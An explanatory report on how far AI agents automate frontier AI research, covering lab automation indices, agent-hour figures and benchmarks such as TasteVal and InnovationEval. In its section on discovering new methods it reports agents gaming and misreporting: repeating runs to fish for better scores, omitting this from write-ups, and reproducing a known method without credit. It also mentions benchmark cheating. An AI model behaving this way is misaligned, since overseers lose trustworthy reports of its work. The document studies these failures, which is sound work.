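# Automated AI research: when AI systems could run much of frontier AI development, and how model releases would show it

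## How a frontier model is made and what automating the research means

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering that people used to do. It has begun at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded from private conversations that lab researchers rely on AI tools as heavily as their employers advertise. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. If AI did much of a lab's research, how soon the public saw the effect in the models on sale would depend on the steps between an idea and a product, and on what counts as "much" of the research.

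### From idea to release

Most ideas for a better model are small, such as a different mix of training data or a change in how the network passes information between its layers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the research as a cycle. Researchers propose and rank ideas, design an experiment (mostly by writing code and gathering data), run it and study the results, which may suggest the next idea. A first experiment usually takes little compute, because the researcher trains only two tiny models, one with the change and one without it, and compares them.

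Small experiments can mislead, so labs repeat the promising ones at larger sizes. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a method that did very well on a test problem in AI safety but did not carry over cleanly to models of the size the company deploys. The method was found by AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. Larger tests are meant to catch such problems before a lab uses an idea in its main training run.

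The main run begins with pretraining. The network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, start at random values. Training software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. *Understanding AI*, an online primer, compares the process to a big loop in a computer program.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training is meant to fix that, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score might depend on whether the model's code passes its tests. Labs need many of these practice tasks, which they call environments. One lab employee at the 2025 workshop described using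 internal AI tools to produce about a thousand of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that benchmark scores rose faster from 2024, which roughly coincided with labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

Staff then evaluate the model by measuring what it can do and looking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they decide whether to release it. The lab's researchers often have the model by this stage. Toner and colleagues report that researchers commonly start using new models for their work before the public can, and Anthropic's chart of code written per engineer marks "internal access" to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, separately from its release. A lab may therefore be speeding up its research with a model that customers have not yet used.

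### Where the computing power goes

A lab uses its computing power, or compute, mainly to run experiments, to train the models it intends to release, and to serve customers by running finished models to answer their requests. Experiments and training together make up R&D compute, and the part used to test ideas is experiment compute. Running a research agent is the same kind of computation as serving a customer, but it counts as R&D compute because the lab does it for research.

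The three uses compete for compute: a chip that is serving customers cannot also be testing an idea, and a lab that brings its final training run forward may have to postpone experiments. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they distribute compute for this sort of reason, and they think outsiders could start tracking it from public sources.

Developers can make a better model by using more compute or better software. Researchers combine the two in a single measure called *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. A *compute multiplier* is one of these gains, a software improvement that gives the same capability for less training compute.

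Suppose a lab's last model took 100 units of compute to train. Researchers then find a way of filtering the training data that gets the same capability from 50 units. That is a 2x compute multiplier. Somebody else improves the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which is worth another 1.5x. If the gains combine fully, the lab has a 3x multiplier and could rebuild its old model with about 33 units. Suppose it spends 400 units on a new model instead:

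effective compute = 400 × 3 = 1,200 units

The new model's training used four times as much computing power as its predecessor's, and new ideas made that computing power three times as effective. Training an equally capable model with the old software would therefore take 12 times the computing power used for the predecessor.

The "if" in that example matters because two improvements may remove the same inefficiency, in which case the second adds little, and a multiplier measured on small models may shrink on large ones. The multiplier also depends on how "the same capability" is measured, since a method can help with coding and nothing else. The scale also doesn't show how much effective compute an automated researcher would need. *Situational Awareness*, a forecasting essay, projected effective compute five years ahead until it crossed such a threshold. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for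 AI R&D* (2026) objects that the threshold rests on "vibes".

Software gains multiply, so faster research increases the yearly total more than proportionally. If a lab's researchers normally find 3x of software gains in a year and AI doubled their pace, they would find 3x every six months, or 9x in a year rather than 6x. These gains don't automatically improve a model already on sale. A better post-training method can often be applied to an existing model, but a better pretraining method generally helps only when the lab trains a new one.

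### Breaking the research into tasks

The share of AI research that AI does depends on what counts as research, and definitions differ. Toner and colleagues count scientific and engineering work that improves AI capabilities, including hardware design that serves this purpose. Chan and colleagues also include safety and security research. Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). This distinction is useful because AI has so far helped more with carrying out work than with choosing it. The skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste.

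Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its closest entry to a frontier lab researcher includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI wanted a finer breakdown, so it compiled more than sixty tasks specific to AI research and sorted them into six phases. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the project, lists these phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

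The data filter from the earlier example would pass through all six. Someone decides to pursue it ahead of twenty other ideas, and someone designs the test, choosing the model sizes and what to compare the filter against. Building means writing the filter and the experiment code. During the run, people or agents watch the training jobs and restart the ones that crash. Analysis has to determine whether the gain is real or a fluke of one run. A memo then communicates the result to the team in charge of the main training run, which may or may not accept it.

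These phases cut across the stages of model development. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model), but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under all three. The run phase includes keeping the service for customers stable, which many people would not call research. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier study on Epoch's site, also divided the work into six areas, including one for studying other people's work but no separate one for building.

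Epoch then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own index, labeled AL0 to AL5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The job of finding out why a training run keeps crashing can illustrate every level.

| Level | Epoch's description, in short | The crashing training run |
|---|---|---|
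| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally convenient; the work itself does not change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Parts go faster; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI reads the logs and lists likely causes; the engineer tests them |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction | AI writes and runs the tests the engineer asks for; the engineer picks which lead to follow |
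| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks for a fix; AI finds the fault and tests a repair, and the engineer approves it |
| AL5, autonomous | Little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run before anyone asks |

The AL4 row resembles a real incident at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Work at this level is AI-led, meaning that an AI does it mostly by itself from high-level instructions while people supervise.

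Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective. A deeper worry is that the task list describes how people do AI research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos to each other, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human lab's. A count of automated tasks would then miss important progress.

Reaching AL5 on every task that matters at once would be *recursive self-improvement* in the strict sense, where AI builds better AI, which then does the same, without human work. Anthropic's essay defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, who heads the company's research institute, described it more simply in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as someone telling the system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so.

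The term also has a looser use. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and reports that many observers consider coding agents that work under an engineer's direction to be far from the real thing. The strict sense is more useful, if only because the loose one covers almost any lab with a coding assistant. But Epoch points out that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI capabilities, could start well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially.

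### Three meanings of a meaningful share

"AI does a meaningful share of our research" could refer to the share of tasks that AI does, the share of compute used for runs that an AI chose on its own, or the share of progress that would not have happened without AI.

A hypothetical lab completes 10,000 research tasks in a year. AI leads 7,000 of them (70%), including nearly all the coding and most of the monitoring. Of the lab's 100 units of R&D compute, 60 go to final training, which people direct, and 40 go to experiments. People also choose the larger experiments, but AI agents may launch small ones on their own judgment, and these use 4 units in total. AI therefore directs 10% of experiment compute and 4% of all R&D compute.

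Software improvements that year raise the lab's effective compute by about 5.7x, or two and a half doublings. If the same people with the same chips would have managed 4x (two doublings) without AI, then AI accounts for half a doubling, or 20% of the year's software progress. That means the lab moved 25% faster than it would have without AI.

All of these figures describe the same lab in the same year. The task share is so far ahead of the other figures because many of the 7,000 tasks had never been slowing the lab down. Experiments still took time to run on the chips, and people still had to decide which results to believe. Anthropic's essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic ran into this limit itself when Claude began writing much more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

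The gap can also run the other way. Suppose the agents had found, in one of their small experiments, a training method worth a further 2x. The year would have brought three and a half doublings, and AI's share of progress would have risen from 20% to about 43% without any change in its shares of tasks and compute.

Shares of progress also do not add up to 100%, so "AI caused 20%" does not mean that people caused the other 80%. Without its people, this lab would make almost no progress, so by the same test they caused nearly all of it.

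Some researchers prefer to measure speed. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as AI help that is worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster. That need not make progress five times faster, because labour is only one of the inputs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a labour acceleration of around 5x.

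Published measurements cover different quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs and, separately, how the company allocates its compute. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers the acceleration. For anyone watching the models on sale, AI's share of the progress is the share that matters, since customers get a model's improvements whoever wrote the code. That share is also very hard to establish. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and still found that much of the confidential evidence supported several plausible readings. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

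## How much of the labs' research work AI already does

AI's share of research tasks is easier to measure than its share of progress, and two labs published figures on AI's role in their research in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude leads about 26% of its AI research and engineering. OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation run for about three hours for every hour people there work. Comparing the two figures doesn't show which lab has automated more, because Anthropic measured a share of work and OpenAI a ratio of hours.

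### Anthropic's automation index

According to IT之家, Anthropic built its index from a sample of internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. The company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from them and sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

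In August 2026, about 26% of the work at Anthropic was classed as AI-led and none as fully autonomous. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. Close collaboration of this kind was therefore the norm.

In February the AI-led share was still below 1%. Part of the jump since then could come from where the line between levels falls, because a task counts toward the share only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4 in a few months. The same could happen again, since two thirds of the work is now at AL3.

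Estimating AI's share of research work from written records probably overstates it. An agent logs everything it does, but a researcher who decides to abandon an idea may write one line about it in Slack, or nothing. A sample of records would therefore underrepresent human work, especially deciding and interpreting, which people mostly do in their heads.

July's tasks also include work that nobody would have done without agents. Suppose a lab's staff carry out 100 tasks a week, and agents then take on 35 more that nobody had found time for, such as tidying old code. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still do the original 100. Anthropic clearly differs from this example because AI does at least large pieces of nearly all the work there, but some of its 26% is probably extra work like this. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the lab is moving, but it can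 still track how much direction people give. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog seems too harsh in calling "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure on the grounds that having AIs changes what work a company does.

Another weakness is that Claude is judging work that Claude helped to do, for the company that makes Claude. A separate model grades the investigator's report, but both are Claude models and may share a blind spot, such as taking an agent's summary of its work at face value. It is also hard to guess which answer Anthropic would prefer. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company published the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A high figure makes that call look more urgent and also advertises Claude.

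### Agent hours and agent spending

The best-known figure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as of mid-August. OpenAI adds up the running time of its research organisation's agents, including subagents that other agents start, and converts the total into eight-hour days. That comes to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. A researcher could reach it by running four agents at once for a little over six hours. Before June, total agent time was below total human time.

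An hour of agent time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Claude's diagnosis of Anthropic's crashing training jobs took a quarter of an agent-workday and replaced two to three days of a person's work. But a researcher might also set five agents on the same bug and keep only the best answer, which uses five times the hours for one fix. If OpenAI's agents did the same jobs twice as fast, the ratio would fall by half, although the lab would be better off. OpenAI describes its agent-workdays as "effort", and does so again in an essay about its business, so readers could easily mistake the figure for three extra researchers for every real one.

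*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That is about twice OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, but the difference means very little. The Anthropic study covered the whole company, including people who close sales and process contracts, while OpenAI counted only its research organisation. The two companies also used different models and different rules for what counts as an agent at work.

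OpenAI's spending figures show how unevenly its researchers use coding agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

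The top figure is nearly twelve times the middle one, which suggests that heavy users account for much of the total. The typical researcher may well have fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays running per day. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Heavy use of coding agents isn't limited to AI research. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, wrote that agent-based engineering took off at OpenAI this year much as it did nearly everywhere else.

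OpenAI also found that its researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began tracking the number in January 2025. The increase coincided with adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without Codex.

Some humbler evidence in the same publication is, to my mind's-eye reader, easy to overlook.

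Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This evidence doesn't rely on grading by a model. People used to do this support work, so new tasks that take little effort with AI can't explain the declines.

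### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the code not attributed to Claude includes automatically generated files.

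The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Whether the lab is getting much more research done depends on how useful the additional code is.

The extra lines of code are probably worth much less, line for line, than the first 100. In October 2025 a writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the guess may now be too low, but the reasoning still applies. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

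Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, and noted that others at METR disagree with the result. Discussion of the post turned partly on a simple limit. Suppose that coding takes up a fraction *c* of researchers' time, and that every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous and nothing else changed, then:

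largest possible increase in useful code = 1 / (1 − *c*)

If coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would only double the results they could finish, and they would need only twice as much code. For an eightfold increase, coding must have filled at least seven eighths of the working day, which seems too high for most researchers. So AI must also be speeding up their other work, or they are using code in place of thought (by trying ten variants instead of choosing one, for instance), or much of the code adds little. One commenter described something like the last two, testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

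Some of the code AI writes would not have been written otherwise, and its value is hard to measure. In Anthropic's own example, from April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had not assigned anybody to spend four years on those errors, presumably because fixing them was worth less than that. Counting the fixes as four years of engineering would therefore overstate their value, though they should still count for something.

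### How often the agents succeed

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. Anthropic had Claude judge staff sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A session counted as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

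OpenAI also used an AI classifier, and sorted tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4 to 8 hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that by its measurements it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which is perhaps a fair description of a system that often needs correcting on day-long tasks.

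The two results don't conflict, because the companies define difficulty and success differently. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can count a task as successful after a person has stepped in. That intervention might be anything from a brief clarification to rescuing a failing task.

Both companies measure success only on tasks people chose to delegate. Researchers presumably keep the work they expect agents to botch, so the success rate across all research tasks would be lower. Selective delegation can also hide improvement, because people hand over harder problems as agents get better. OpenAI also had to leave out tasks whose outcome it couldn't establish. These probably include many of the most research-like tasks, such as working out whether a surprising result is real, which nobody may know for weeks.

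### What people still do

People at both labs still choose the direction of research. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says people still provide research taste, which includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

OpenAI's data on agent output fit this description. The company used Epoch AI's phases of research to classify the text and code its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction.

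This is weaker evidence than it seems, because plans are short. An agent could set a lab's research agenda for a year in a two-page memo, which would be tiny compared with the code needed to carry it out. Counting decisions is better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and finds that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. But not all of these users were AI researchers, and interactive sessions are designed to have a person giving instructions.

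Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could make some of the choices that researchers make. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

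Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply favour other Claude models. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing the known results of the researchers' choices with imagined results. The improvement over five months is better evidence than either percentage, but it only concerns choosing the next step in an investigation, a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

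Human control over the rest of the work may be weaker than the index suggests, because a task stays at AL4 however quickly a person approves the result. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is now the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and staff have begun building tools to keep track of it. If engineers approve work they have only skimmed, the absence of AL5 work partly reflects the company's sign-off rules, and some tasks could become fully autonomous without any improvement in the model.

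I would still put fairly high confidence in the broad finding that people set research direction in mid-2026.

Two competing labs report this limit on AI autonomy, and both had reason to advertise more autonomy if their systems had it. How far agents shape smaller choices, by deciding which results to highlight or which options to list, is much less certain. Almost all the evidence comes from what companies volunteer, which Toner and colleagues call "patchy". Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor measures such as the automation index.

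## How well AI agents do research on their own

The labs' figures on AI's share of research come from projects in which a person picked the task and could step in when the agent went wrong. To find out what agents can do alone, researchers have to set a problem, fix a budget and let the agent work without help. In 2026, agents did very well in such tests when a program could score each attempt within minutes, but badly when they had to invent a method or decide what would settle a question.

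### Tasks with an automatic score

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems. AI agents and human experts both get a starting solution, between one and six H100s (Nvidia chips that labs use for training) and a way to score their progress. Given two hours, the best agents of that year scored about four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and given 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

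PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training scored 41% after 48 hours of work.

Those scores are for models that the labs replaced long ago. METR has since made RE-Bench part of a larger set of tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists newer experiments in which agents beat human experts at similar problems. In one, agents beat the human baseline for speeding up the training of a model about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

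### Time horizons

A benchmark score doesn't show how hard a task an agent can manage. METR's *time horizon* puts difficulty on a single scale, the time a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

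chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 has a predicted chance of about 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, is a little over an hour.

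A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of about that length, it solved roughly a third on every attempt and another third on none. A lab could learn which tasks an agent solves reliably and delegate accordingly.

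Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that 50% horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

One reason for the warning is a shortage of long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Three extra successes among those 31 would raise an agent's success rate on long tasks by about ten percentage points. If the agent succeeds at most of them, the curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than nearly all the tasks in the suite.

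METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also noisy. A task it lists at ten hours might really take five, and such errors flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the best models' horizons come out too long. Using one method, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this would shorten them by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

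Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. An agent may get a passing score in a way the task doesn't allow, and evaluators must decide whether to count the attempt. METR (2026) found that the measured horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is ordinary work for METR researchers, so a time horizon of many hours on software tasks evidently doesn't carry over to all research of the same length.

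### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste is harder to test than coding because a good idea can fail through bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, builds and runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's company, P-Zero Research, wrote eight new problems for the test, on topics such as choosing pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts.

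Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100. P-Zero recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem with the same coding model, and used the best attempt as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn call this ratio a compute multiplier, though it compares two researchers rather than two ways of training a model.

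In P-Zero's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 was about level with the experts. In the published version, the newer Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as they were, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

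The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of a speed-up. Both trends can hold because scores tend to flatten late in an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Those hours are valuable to a lab that is short of chips, but "2.3 times the taste" does not mean ideas that are 2.3 times as good.

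The winning ideas were also modest. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the result counts less against the agents. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Perhaps nobody invents much in 40 hours on one chip. If so, TasteVal provides good evidence about everyday experimental judgement but little about the rarer ideas that change how labs train models.

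Models were still weak at checking their results. Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just random variation. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

### Discovering a new method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers much more of a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents in this test try to match the achievement of a recent machine-learning paper they have never seen. The first round used the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

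The agents did not have to reinvent SDPO itself. They had to develop a post-training technique that was new to them and scored better than a strong existing baseline. That meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, analysing the results and deciding when to give up. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and blocked their access to the internet. It then compared their improvement with SDPO's:

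share of SDPO's gain = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, a score of 53.5 would be 35% of the gain. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from outside the task's scope. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the improvement within scope, the share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

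Both agents overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the true average, on average, so a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

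Newer models did not solve the task either, though they had probably seen the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model fell short of the published result. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. This is also a reason to doubt that models have mastered the kind of replication PaperBench tests, whatever they would now score on it.

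In the full report's subtitle, Owen (2026) answers "No" to whether AI can automate AI research. The agents found nothing comparable to SDPO, and people would have had to check all of the agents' claims, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

The "No" seems right for these agents, but Epoch set a high bar by comparing them with SDPO, a single paper that researchers know about because it worked. Many capable people have used 3,000 GPU-hours on a post-training idea and had nothing to publish. Epoch didn't compare the agents with a group of researchers who set out on the same problem, so the result doesn't show how far the agents are behind a typical researcher.

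In an experiment with a similar aim, Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original researchers to review the resulting papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for GPUs. It did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

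The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases are unlikely to explain the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviewers also never accepted the papers, even after dozens of rounds of revision. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software and saw nearly all the same failures.

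TasteVal's results look much better than these, probably mainly because its designers had already done part of the research. Someone at P-Zero had chosen a problem worth solving and written a fast, reliable score that the model could improve step by step. The agents in the other two experiments had to notice when a whole approach was failing, and they did this poorly.

### Agents at work on real models

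The labs have also described agents working on their actual products. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had independently post-trained a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, the researcher prompted Sol to work out the training settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that the run was going properly. The script therefore already existed, and the recipe appears to have been OpenAI's. By OpenAI's account, Sol did work that would have taken researchers weeks, but that work consisted of running a training job. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left Sol's role out of the 81-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

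Sol made a more measurable difference to kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. OpenAI reports that Sol autonomously rewrote and optimised its production kernels, and that this and Sol's other kernel work cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Here too, people had prepared for the work. OpenAI had trained Sol specifically to write kernels in two programming languages that the company maintains, and had invested heavily in tools for checking that the new kernels were correct. The gain is also in running a finished model, which frees chips but doesn't by itself make the next model more capable.

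The best published case from 2026 of agents improving a training method is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, the experiment with the GPT-2-sized model. The company Prime Intellect had agents search through training configurations on a large scale, and reported that they beat the human baseline. People supplied the goal and a program that scored every attempt on training speed and model quality. The agents did the searching, which is real research work and tiring for people, but only a narrow part of research.

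In another 2026 experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, several agents working in parallel improved a method for training a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed a limited human baseline. An automatic score also guided this search.

No published case yet shows an AI agent choosing a problem, inventing a method and getting it into a frontier model without human involvement. Labs keep their best training methods secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that this hasn't happened inside them.

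Conference acceptances of agent-written papers are weak evidence of how well agents do research. A developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

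### What the tests leave out

Frontier researchers often start with a complaint rather than a score, such as customers saying that the model gives up too easily on long tasks, and must work out what it means and how to measure it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of this by withholding the scoring method on four of their problems. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen the scoring method.

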